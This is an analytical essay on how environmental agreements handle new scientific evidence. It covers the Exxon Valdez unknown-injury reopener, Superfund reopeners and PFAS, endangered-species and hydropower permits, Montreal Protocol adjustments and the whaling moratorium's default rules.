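In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The United States and Alaska sued Exxon and settled their civil claims in October 1991. The *Agreement and Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 1991) required Exxon to pay $900 million in instalments ending in September 2001. In return the governments gave up nearly all further civil claims. The exception was a "Reopener for Unknown Injury" worth up to $100 million, which Rodgers (2005) describes as part of the inducement to settle.

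| Condition for a claim | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| Made between 1 September 2002 and 1 September 2006 | Harm that scientists linked to the spill later |
| "Substantial loss or substantial decline" in a population, habitat or species | Lesser injuries, which could support an ordinary damages claim |
| Injury that "could not reasonably have been known" or anticipated in 1991 | Harm that any one of six government trustees should have expected from the information available |
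| Money needed for restoration projects | Compensation for the years when wildlife was depleted |
| Cost not "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits | Expensive repairs that would achieve little |
| Detailed plans sent to Exxon 90 days before the demand | Claims that were not ready by early June 2006 |

The clause did not adjust the $100 million for inflation. By 2006 it was worth only about $67 million in 1991 prices.

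The parties bargained hard over these limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report by the United States and the State of Alaska* (2015), Exxon argued that $900 million was already enough to cover unknown harm. The governments told the court in 1991 that the clause was insurance and that they did not expect to need it.

Ten years later, federal scientists surveyed the beaches and found oil below the surface that was still toxic. They estimated that it was breaking down by 0 to 4 per cent a year, far more slowly than expected. Even at 4 per cent, half of it would remain after 17 years. Sea otters and harlequin ducks feed on those beaches, and the oil seemed to be holding back their recovery.

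The governments sent Exxon a restoration plan on 31 May 2006. On 31 August, the day before the window closed, they demanded $92,240,982, a figure the Alaska Department of Law announced. They called it a preliminary estimate because they still had to find out where all the oil was and how to make it decay faster. Exxon declined to help pay for the studies, so the trustees used money from the original settlement.

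The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska (2011) recorded Exxon's position that it had "no further obligations under the Agreement". Exxon's lawyers argued that the governments were planning more cleanup, not restoration, and that the settlement had released the company from cleanup. Loy (2012), in *Judge rules against Exxon on 'reopener'*, reports that the judge refused to rule on this argument because the governments had not yet filed a claim in court. Rick Steiner, a retired University of Alaska professor, had asked the judge to order Exxon to pay, but the decision did not resolve the dispute. A campaign group warned in Petroleum News that the claim would expire in June 2016.

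The studies gradually weakened the claim. A model estimated that moderately or heavily oiled patches remained at 64 sites, along 3.6 of the 1,750 kilometres of coast that the spill had first reached. Scientists tested a method of injecting oxygen and nutrients under the beaches and found it suitable for only nine sites. Anchorage Daily News' *Exxon Valdez oil spill saga reaches anticlimactic end in federal court* (2015) puts the cost of treating those nine at about $4 million. Otter and duck numbers had returned to pre-spill levels, and the trustees classified both as recovered in November 2014. The governments withdrew their demand in October 2015 because they could no longer show a substantial loss.

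Withdrawing was probably right on that evidence, but the delay helped Exxon. The animals had taken about 24 years to recover, and the clause paid only for restoration, so it could not compensate the public for any of that time.

Critics also objected to the deadline. In 2006 government lawyers thought they could not prove that the spill had caused the collapse of the Sound's herring. In September 2015, federal scientists published evidence that even very low exposure to oil causes lasting heart defects in young herring. Kate McLaughlin, who headed a local environmental group, complained that under the agreement "the world froze in 2006". A later deadline might not have been enough, because the governments would still have needed a project to restore the herring, and the Department of Justice saw no evidence that removing the remaining oil would help the fish.

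Bill Brighton, one of the federal lawyers who negotiated the settlement, replied that even complex litigation needs an end, and asked whether the governments should keep a case open for decades while the science improved. The trustees also still had more than $200 million, which they could spend on the oil without meeting the reopener's conditions. This is a fair defence of the outcome for the Sound, but that money came from the original settlement, so the reopener had produced nothing.

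### Superfund settlements

Superfund, the 1980 US law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters clean up a site or repay the cost. A company that settles usually receives a covenant not to sue, a promise that the government will not bring further claims.

Congress limited that promise in 1986. Section 122(f)(6), in the U.S. Code's *§ 9622. Settlements*, generally requires an exception for liability arising from conditions that are unknown when the government certifies the cleanup as complete. The main exemptions from this requirement are for minor contributors, for waste that the company destroys or moves to a secure site, and for "extraordinary circumstances". The statute does not cap later claims or set an expiry date for the exception.

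EPA's model settlement goes further, as *Achieving "Some" Upfront Certainty and Resolve in Superfund Settlements* (Feltman-Frank, 2022) explains. The government can reopen the settlement if EPA discovers unknown conditions or receives new information, and then finds that the remedy does not protect health or the environment. An undiscovered buried drum would be an unknown condition. A study showing that a known chemical is more toxic than previously thought would be new information, so this second ground allows a change in understanding to trigger revision. EPA's guidance on these covenants (EPA, 1987) explicitly included health studies that undermine the cleanup levels it had relied on. But a new analysis of old data does not count, nor does a better technology if the existing remedy still protects people.

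Once EPA has certified a cleanup, whether information counts as new depends on what EPA knew on that date, judged mainly from its own records. A company therefore has good reason to report everything it finds before then, because information already in EPA's files won't count as new. EPA can certify a cleanup without finding that the site is safe. It certified General Electric's dredging of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, from the Hudson River in New York while deferring its judgement on whether the remedy was protective. New York State sued, but a federal court upheld the certificate in 2021. The court also suggested that a later finding of "not protective" would have to rest on new data, which would probably allow the government to reopen the settlement.

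#### Five-year reviews and PFAS

If hazardous substances remain at a site, EPA has to check at least every five years whether the remedy still protects people and the environment. These reviews can produce the evidence for a reopener. They can also lead EPA to investigate a site again without reopening the settlement.

New toxicology can greatly change exposure limits, as it did for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In 2016 EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of the two best-known types, PFOA and PFOS, combined. In 2022 it lowered the advisory level for PFOA alone to 0.004 parts per trillion, and in 2024 it set an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion for each. By June 2020 EPA had identified 233 priority Superfund sites with PFAS in the groundwater, and a remedy designed for solvents or metals may do nothing about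 PFAS.

EPA has used five-year reviews to make companies look for PFAS at old sites. Mondaq's *Navigating Sites With PFAS Through The Superfund Process Is Going To Be A Bumpy Ride* quotes an industry lawyer who called such reviews "fishing expeditions". The article sees some merit in his complaint, because PFAS are almost everywhere, but accepts that it is hard to object to EPA using the reviews this way. In a bulletin on PFAS in these reviews, EPA (2024) advises that data and observations should support any finding about whether a remedy is protective.

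EPA's power to act on what it finds has also grown. In July 2024 PFOA and PFOS became "hazardous substances" under Superfund. This gives EPA its full powers to order cleanups and recover the costs, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Developments* reports that EPA confirmed the listing in September 2025 after reviewing it for possible repeal.

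It is less certain when PFAS reopen a settlement. If EPA did not know PFAS were at the site, Feltman-Frank thinks the unknown-conditions test is clearly met. If EPA knew they were there but not how toxic they were, it has to rely on new information. Feltman-Frank expects EPA to argue that the listing itself is new information, but there is little guidance on what counts. A company could reply that a change in the law adds no information about the site. The health studies behind the listing would be a firmer basis for reopening.

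#### New Bedford Harbor

The harbour at New Bedford, Massachusetts, shows how much a reopener can be worth. A predecessor of the electronics company AVX made capacitors with PCBs there. In 1992 AVX settled for $66 million, before EPA had chosen a remedy for most of the harbour. The governments reserved the right to seek more from AVX if they discovered previously unknown conditions or if certain cleanup costs passed $130.5 million.

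By the end of 2011 the costs had passed $430 million, and in April 2012 EPA ordered AVX to do the remaining work. After mediation, AVX agreed to pay another $366.25 million, more than five times the original sum. The United States and Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Enter Supplemental Consent Decree* (2013) estimated that the payment would let EPA finish in five to seven years instead of about 40. EPA's *Community Update Supplemental Consent Decree* (2013) confirms that the court approved the deal and that the governments had used the reopeners to obtain it.

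They still faced a real risk of losing in court. They expected AVX to argue that the supposedly unknown conditions were "known, or at least knowable" when EPA chose its remedies. They also expected a dispute over which costs counted toward the $130.5 million trigger, because the 1992 settlement excluded increases that resulted from changes to the cleanup plan.

In the new deal the governments gave up both reopeners for cleanup and kept only one for damage to natural resources. When some members of the public objected, the governments replied that finality had probably raised AVX's payment, and that the statute requires an unknown-conditions reopener only when the company does the cleanup itself. By then they had more than 20 years of information about the harbour, so less was left to discover than in 1992. But if the cleanup cost more than expected, the public would have to pay the difference.

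### The "No Surprises" rule

US policy on endangered species puts most of this risk on the government. A landowner whose logging or building would harm a protected species can get a permit by carrying out a habitat conservation plan. The Clinton administration announced its "No Surprises" policy in 1994, and the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service made it a regulation in 1998. The policy protects landowners who properly carry out their plans.

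The rule distinguishes between two kinds of event. "Changed circumstances" are those that the landowner and the agency can reasonably anticipate and plan for, such as a fire in a fire-prone area. The landowner must carry out any response the plan contains, but if it contains none, the agency cannot require one without the landowner's consent, even though the event was foreseeable. Landowners therefore have an incentive to keep the list of changed circumstances short, and the agency has to resist this before it issues the permit.

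"Unforeseen circumstances" are changes that nobody could reasonably have anticipated and that seriously harm the species. The agency must prove they exist. It may then adjust how the landowner manages land already set aside, but it needs the landowner's consent to require more land, water or money, or to place new restrictions on other land. It can take further measures at its own expense.

Defenders of the policy argue that landowners would not sign up without it. The government issued only 14 of these permits in the programme's first ten years, but more than 200 plans were in force by the late 1990s. The policy probably contributed to that growth, although the government was also promoting the plans more actively and protecting more species on private land. The hold-up problem also arises here, because a landowner with no promise that the terms are final might prefer to clear the habitat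 before a protected animal arrives.

Conservation biologists replied that surprises are normal in nature, and that some of these permits last 50 years or more. They also doubted that the government would pay. The rule lets the agency spend its own money but does not provide any, so when Congress offers no funds, the species goes without added protection.

As a last resort, a separate rule lets the agency revoke a permit if continuing the activity would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery and nobody has fixed the problem in time. Revocation is drastic, and it comes late, when the species is already in serious trouble. Environmental groups challenged both rules, but a federal court upheld them in 2007.

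A well-written plan can avoid much of this difficulty. Plum Creek's plan, for example, included a trigger for warming streams, so enforcing that trigger would not be a surprise. Agencies can also include triggers for changes in scientific understanding, as long as they specify the response and its maximum cost. But, as in the cases on adaptive plans, a promise merely to consider further measures secures very little.

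### Hydropower licences

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses most non-federal hydropower projects in the United States. A project's first licence can run for up to 50 years, and later ones run for 30 to 50. Under the Federal Power Act, the Commission can alter a licence only if the licensee agrees. It therefore includes reopener articles when it issues a licence, so that the licensee consents to changes in advance.

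A standard article on fish and wildlife allows the Commission to order "reasonable" changes to a dam's structures and operation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or on the recommendation of the Secretary of the Interior or a state wildlife agency. Tribes, environmental groups and others can petition the Commission but cannot force it to act. Before ordering changes, the Commission must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which often consists of written evidence and arguments. A licensee can challenge the order in court, where the Commission needs substantial evidence for its findings of fact. The licensee normally pays for the changes.

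As written, this article is much broader than the Exxon reopener because it has no fixed cap or claim window and does not require the problem to be new. In a 1994 policy statement, however, the Commission narrowed the article's use for cumulative effects, which are the combined effects of several projects on a river. The Commission said it would use the standard articles to address these effects only if they were unknown when it issued the licence or resulted from changed circumstances.

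The Commission also has wide discretion not to act. After the government listed California's spring-run Chinook salmon as threatened in 1999, an environmental group tried to make the Commission consult federal biologists about a dam project that Pacific Gas and Electric operated under a 1980 licence. In *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. FERC* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled that the reopener allowed the Commission to act but did not oblige it to, so the Commission had no duty to consult.

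The Commission appears to have rarely used these articles against a licensee's wishes, though there seems to be no reliable national count. Some licensees may have agreed to changes because they knew the Commission could order them, and those changes would not be recorded as uses of the articles. Even so, a power is weaker than its wording suggests if it depends on a regulator's willingness to confront a licensee.

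### The choices that drafters have to make

The four arrangements differ on five points.

| | Exxon Valdez | Superfund model settlement | No Surprises | Hydropower licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as new | Injury no trustee could reasonably have anticipated | Conditions or information unknown to EPA | Events nobody could reasonably have anticipated | Novelty usually not required |
| Who must make the case | The governments | EPA | The wildlife agency | The Commission |
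| Cap | $100 million | None | No extra land, water or money without consent | None, but changes must be "reasonable" |
| Time window | Four years | None | Life of the permit | Life of the licence |
| Who pays if the clause applies | Exxon | The company | Mostly the government | The licensee |

The definition of new evidence probably causes the most trouble. If it excludes whatever someone could reasonably have anticipated, a party opposing revision can search old files for an early warning. Hungary's plea of unforeseen change failed partly for this reason. Drafters can avoid much of the argument by attaching a dated record of what the parties know and assume, and counting any evidence that contradicts it as new.

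The burden of proof includes having to start the legal dispute. In New Bedford, EPA could order AVX to act and leave the company to decide whether to resist, whereas in Alaska the governments had to finish a plan, pay for the studies and then sue. The facts were also stronger in New Bedford, where the governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, so the procedure cannot explain the whole difference in results.

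A cap is in effect insurance that the public sells to the company. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that further harm will cost $300 million to repair. Without a cap, the company's expected cost is $30 million. A cap of $100 million reduces that to $10 million and leaves the public with the other $20 million, so the government should ask for at least $20 million more at signing. The government can't calculate this amount for harm that nobody has foreseen, which is a reason to set the cap high and link it to inflation.

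A time window should match how quickly evidence is likely to arrive. Exxon's window opened a year after its last payment. That timing suited Exxon's accounting but had little to do with how long problems with oil or herring take to appear. If a party needs a firm deadline, the clause could let the other side register a suspected harm before that date and complete the evidence afterwards. The governments in effect did this for the oil, but they could not add the herring later.

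Drafters can also require payment in advance. BP's $20.8 billion settlement for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill includes $700 million for natural-resource damage that scientists discover later, and BP has no say in how the trustees spend it. That is only about 3 per cent of the total, whereas Exxon's reopener could have added 11 per cent to its civil payment. But the trustees have BP's money without having to prove that the harm was unforeseeable. However, with this approach the parties have to guess the amount before they know what the harm will be.

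## Who decides that the science has changed, and who may change the text

At New Bedford, EPA judged the evidence itself and then ordered AVX to finish the cleanup. Governments rarely give anyone that kind of power over them, so treaty drafters have to decide who can certify that the evidence has changed and who can alter the obligation. If governments keep both powers, a government that would lose from a revision can attack the science without admitting that it objects to the cost. Some governments won't sign a treaty that gives both powers to an expert body.

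Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, expert panels assess the evidence and governments decide whether to change the text. Governments can use a quick procedure to tighten existing controls, but must use a slower one to add new chemicals.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes

Negotiators signed the Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, so they expected to revise it. The review clause, which appears in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, sets the timetable for the experts. Article 2(9) contains the rules for adjusting controls, as reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, and in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Together they work as follows:

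1. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they must examine.
2. The panels report within a year.
3. The parties use the reports to assess their controls, at least every four years.
4. The Secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
5. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the adjustment needs a two-thirds majority.
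6. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

An adjustment can only affect chemicals that the Protocol already controls. It can cut the amount a country may produce or consume, or it can revise a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the weight that converts tonnes of the chemical into units of damage. Suppose a country may consume 1,000 weighted tonnes of a gas with a weight of 0.1, which allows it 10,000 actual tonnes. If scientists find that the gas does more damage than they thought and the parties raise the weight to 0.125, the country may consume only 8,000 actual tonnes.

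At first, the countries voting for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few large consumers could block it. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. An adjustment backed by all 110 developing countries voting but only 20 of 40 developed countries would fail, despite having 130 of the 150 votes. The vote is a last resort, but it affects talks aimed at consensus because a lone objector knows the others can outvote it.

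To add a chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Once the 1997 amendment was in force, it applied to each further country 90 days after that country ratified, according to the text reproduced by the University of Oregon. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the amendment commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, counted 164 ratifications, although every country belongs to the Protocol itself.

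Limiting adjustments to listed chemicals probably helped governments accept that others could outvote them. A government that joined in 1987 knew which of its industries a vote could affect.

### CFCs from 1987 to 1996

CFCs, once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, show how quickly adjustments can work. The table gives developed countries' limits as a share of their 1986 level.

| Decision | Limit on the main CFCs |
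|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Within about five years, the parties replaced a plan to halve CFCs by 1998 with one to end them by 1996, apart from small exemptions. Developing countries had until 2010.

The London and Copenhagen adjustments both followed new scientific assessments, published in 1989 and 1991. The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. They took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

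The original text, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, also contained a useful default, under which the final cut to 50 per cent would apply unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have left the cut in place.

The parties used both procedures for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to the ozone layer. They added controls on HCFCs by amendment in 1992. Three years later they tightened the cap by adjustment, changing one figure in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Adjustments can also loosen controls. In 2018 the parties used one to allow developed countries small amounts of HCFCs for servicing existing fire-fighting equipment and a few other uses.

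### Why the parties kept tightening the controls

The procedure only partly explains the Protocol's success. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to persuade and monitor. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes how some businesses that had lobbied against the Protocol developed profitable substitutes and, by the early 1990s, wanted stricter controls to expand the market for them.

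The Protocol also banned imports of controlled chemicals from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join, though researchers disagree about how much this mattered. China and India stayed out at first because the Protocol offered too little financial and technical help. The parties responded in 1990 by agreeing on a fund to help developing countries comply, and both countries then joined.

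The parties would probably have used the voting rule much less if CFCs had had no affordable substitutes. The rule mainly made it faster to tighten the controls. Once enough governments were willing, every party had to comply within months, and opponents could not delay the change by refusing to ratify it.

### When the experts report and governments do not act

The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continued, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of December 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

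A trigger based on a single year's ozone hole would have misled the parties in 2026. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. Scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expected the ozone layer to recover. A panel that has followed the data for decades is better placed than a meeting of diplomats to judge whether a large hole changes the outlook for recovery.

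More worrying evidence concerns feedstocks, controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the parties exempted feedstocks because they assumed only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the team's estimate that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, although earlier projections had shown it falling. At current rates, these emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

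This is the kind of evidence that a trigger on understanding should catch, because countries can comply fully while the emissions continue. But Article 6 obliges the parties only to assess their controls, not to change them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the parties adopted 20 decisions at their meeting, five months before the study appeared, but postponed one on feedstocks. Ending the exemption would probably also require the slower procedure, because the exemption is part of the Protocol's definition of production.

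Governments also make the final decision on funding. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion from the Protocol's fund for 2027–2029, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That is 54 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate and 28 per cent less than the fund received for the previous three years.

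### Which treaties change most often

The Montreal Protocol is a single, unusually successful treaty. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) examined 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, states had added a protocol or amendment to 141 of them (38 per cent) and had never formally changed the other 230.

Laurens and colleagues used an event-history model, which estimates how the features of a treaty affect the rate at which states change it. In their version the clock restarts after each change. The rate at which a treaty with features x undergoes its kth change, t days after the previous one, is

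hₖ(t | x) = h₀ₖ(t) × exp(βx),

where h₀ₖ is the baseline rate for that stage and β measures the effect of the features. The hazard ratio, exp(β), compares treaties that differ by one unit in a feature. A ratio of 2 for treaties with an amendment clause means that states change them at twice the rate of otherwise similar treaties without one. The table gives the ratios after controls for other features, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

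| Feature | All changes | Protocols only | Amendments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signatories that have not ratified | 25.98* | 85.60* | 67.43* |
| New members (logarithm) | 1.41* | 1.29* | 1.54* |
| Regular meeting of governments | 1.67 | 3.40* | 4.59* |
| Clause on amendments or additions | 2.02* | 0.88 | 5.19* |
| Channels for outside experts or the public | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.41* |

The figure of 26 looks so large because it compares a treaty that no signatory has ratified with one that all have. A difference of ten percentage points in the share of signatories that have ratified goes with a rate about 39 per cent higher. Laurens and colleagues think other governments see from missing ratifications that the terms need to change, as they did from China's and India's refusal. New members can also change what the majority wants, as they did in the whaling convention before it set commercial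 catch limits at zero.

The result for regular meetings is less certain. It is not statistically significant when the researchers analyse all changes together, but it is when they analyse protocols and amendments separately. It also becomes significant for all changes together if they exclude MARPOL, the tanker pollution treaty, which lacks such a body but which states have changed more often than any other treaty in the sample.

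Treaties with channels for outside experts did not change more often, and they were amended less often. This is weak evidence against scientific panels because the researchers coded public participation and expert committees as one feature. A treaty that merely encourages public participation was coded the same as one with a permanent panel of scientists. The link with fewer amendments also disappeared in other versions of the analysis.

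These ratios don't show that adding a feature would make states revise a treaty more often. Governments that expect to revise a treaty have more reason to include an amendment clause and regular meetings, so their expectations could explain both the design and the later changes. Laurens and colleagues control for the subject of the treaty, how demanding it is and how far its members disagree, but accept that other causes may remain. They don't judge whether new science prompted the changes they count, or whether those changes helped. They also leave out decisions that governments take at meetings without amending the treaty, which are common.

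*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* looks for causes of change across 647 agreements and finds that those with more restrictions on trade tend to have more amendments and attract more members. It describes regular meetings and amendment procedures as enabling change rather than causing it. This fits the history of CFCs, where the procedure was available from the start but companies with substitutes to sell helped create the demand for stricter limits.

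### How parties use uncertainty

A government that dislikes a revision can usually resist it without proving the science wrong, by asking for another study, proposing a stricter standard of proof or questioning the choice of experts. Noelle Eckley's *Dependable Dynamism* (2002), on scientific assessment in consensus negotiations, helps explain how parties exploit uncertainty in this way and why they should settle the rules of assessment before a dispute begins.

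These tactics are especially powerful when decisions require consensus. Suppose 40 countries must all accept a scientific finding, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting because the finding hurts its interests. The chance that no country objects is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. On average only two countries would object, far too few to block a decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

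Parties can more easily agree on what counts as evidence before they know whose products it will affect. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lived toxic chemicals, for example, sets numerical tests in advance. A chemical meets the test for persistence if its half-life is more than two months in water or six months in soil. Governments can still argue about the measurements, but they can't easily demand a stricter test just because a chemical matters to one of their industries.

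Rules agreed early help less when the evidence implies that somebody has misreported. The Protocol's panels found that atmospheric measurements implied higher emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries had reported. Talks on this gap were among the most heated at one meeting of the parties, according to the IISD, and KT Press reports that it was still a concern in November 2026. But the measurements let the panels check national reports without relying on the countries concerned.

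### Independence and acceptance

An expert body is useful only if it can report unwelcome findings and the parties still accept them. These aims conflict because governments trust a panel more readily when they choose its members and questions, but that control also lets them avoid findings they dislike. AI developers that choose their own outside reviewers face a similar problem.

Governments have continued to accept the Montreal panels partly because the panels stay out of policy. In July 2026 Woodcock, a member of the technology panel, said that its advice was always policy-neutral and that it had no intention of interfering in any party's regulatory process, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. He added that regulatory delays could affect which alternatives were available. This restraint makes the panels less threatening but also easier to ignore, as the decisions on feedstocks and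 funding suggest.

Drafters can give a finding more force without letting experts rewrite the treaty. A panel's finding could require the parties to vote within a year, or it could trigger a limited tightening of the commitments unless two thirds of the parties vote to stop it, much like the default in the 1987 text. Governments would then fight harder over who sits on the panel. The agreement should therefore set out from the start how members are appointed and which questions the panel must answer, guarantee the panel's budget, and prevent the parties from replacing members or editing findings during a review.

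With only two parties, each could name one expert and the two experts could choose a third, so that neither side controlled the majority. If the experts could not agree on the third, a named outside institution would have to choose, because otherwise one side could block the review by rejecting every candidate.

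## Review dates, expiry dates and the outcome if nobody agrees

Even when the parties trust an expert panel, they may disagree about what to do with its findings. If they cannot agree after a scheduled review, the old terms usually continue by default, whereas an expiry clause ends them.

Suppose members need a three-quarters majority either to lift a ban or to renew it. If 60 per cent want to keep the ban and 40 per cent want to lift it, neither side has enough votes. The ban then survives if it continues by default and ends if it expires by default, even though the members' views and the evidence are the same in both cases. The default decides the outcome whenever support for lifting the ban is between 25 and 75 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, like the one for adjusting controls in the Montreal Protocol, the range narrows to between 33 and 67 per cent. Under consensus, the default decides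 the outcome unless the members are unanimous. A review changes the outcome only if its findings change enough members' minds to move support outside the range.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has been in that range for years. Its founding convention of 1946 aimed to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission sets binding catch limits, and changing one requires three quarters of the votes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018).

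In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set the commercial catch limit for every whale stock at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required the Commission to carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". The Commission did not promise to change the limit. The amendment also did not specify what would happen if the assessment came late or the members disagreed about it, so the limit would stay at zero until three quarters of the members voting chose another number.

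The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee spent eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catch limits, much like the later tuna rule. The Commission endorsed it in 1994, but noted in the late 1990s that members also wanted a system of inspectors and observers before they would consider any limit above zero. Talks on inspection had reached an impasse by 2007, and the Commission has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit.

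Inspection was a reasonable demand because the tuna fleets had under-reported their catches for years. But the 1982 paragraph had not mentioned inspection, and members that opposed whaling on any terms could now keep the limit at zero by rejecting every inspection scheme.

*Another close call* reports that in 2006 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the whaling ban was "no longer necessary". Japan's commissioner, Morimoto, called the meeting historic in *Closing Statement to 58th Annual Meeting International Whaling Commission*. But a declaration needs only a simple majority and doesn't change any catch limit. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

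*Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (2018), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out a more detailed Japanese proposal. The scientists would use the 1994 procedure to calculate limits for abundant stocks by 2020, and a new committee of members committed to "sustainable whaling" would recommend limits to the Commission. Japan also wanted to amend the convention so that a simple majority could change the rules whenever a relevant committee had recommended the change by consensus.

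The package lost by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast to pass. Its opponents cast only 60 per cent of the votes, so if the ban had been due to expire that year unless three quarters of voters renewed it, the same vote would have ended it. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in July, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

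### A broken promise or a successful ban

In explaining its withdrawal, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the Commission was legally obliged to consider changing the ban by 1990 and had never properly done so. Supporters of whaling add that the Scientific Committee had not advised that conservation required a total ban. In 2014 Japan asked the members that had rejected its request for a minke whale catch to give their legal or scientific reasons. Japan says most replied with a general statement of support for the moratorium.

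Defenders of the ban point to its effect on whale populations. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the 20th century and reduced many populations by up to 90 per cent, but numbers have slowly climbed since the ban, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). ORCA, a whale conservation charity, says in *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026) that the moratorium is widely regarded as one of modern conservation's great achievements. At the 2018 meeting, New Zealand rejected the complaint that the Commission had failed to set catch limits, saying the Commission had set them at zero. The European Union objected that scientists had not resolved discrepancies in their counts of Antarctic minke whales, and Costa Rica said that many species had barely recovered.

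Both readings can be right, because recovery is evidence that the ban worked and also what the promised assessment was supposed to look for. The better the ban worked, the stronger the case for at least considering a small catch from the most abundant stocks. Japan claims that the members never properly considered this. That is too strong if it means they ignored the question, since they repeatedly debated and voted on such proposals. Its better argument is that no scientific finding would have been enough. Many members oppose commercial whaling whatever the counts show, and a clause about evidence can't settle whether people should hunt whales at all.

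The default also did less to restrain whalers than to preserve the treaty text. Norway objected to the ban in 1982, so it was never bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with an objection and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan dropped its objection in 1988 under pressure from the United States and relied on the convention's exemption for research whaling, according to The Tokyo Foundation. When Japan later left the Commission, it lost that exemption in international waters. Its total limit became 227 whales, compared with a peak of 1,454 under the moratorium.

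For 2026, Japan authorised a commercial catch of up to 412 whales, and Norway set a quota of 1,400 but usually catches far fewer. Catches would probably have fallen a good deal even without the ban, because people lost interest in whale meat. Consumption in Japan fell from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000 now, according to WAMC.

The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling was still in place after its meeting in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling was dropped on the last day. Similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024 were also dropped, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026).

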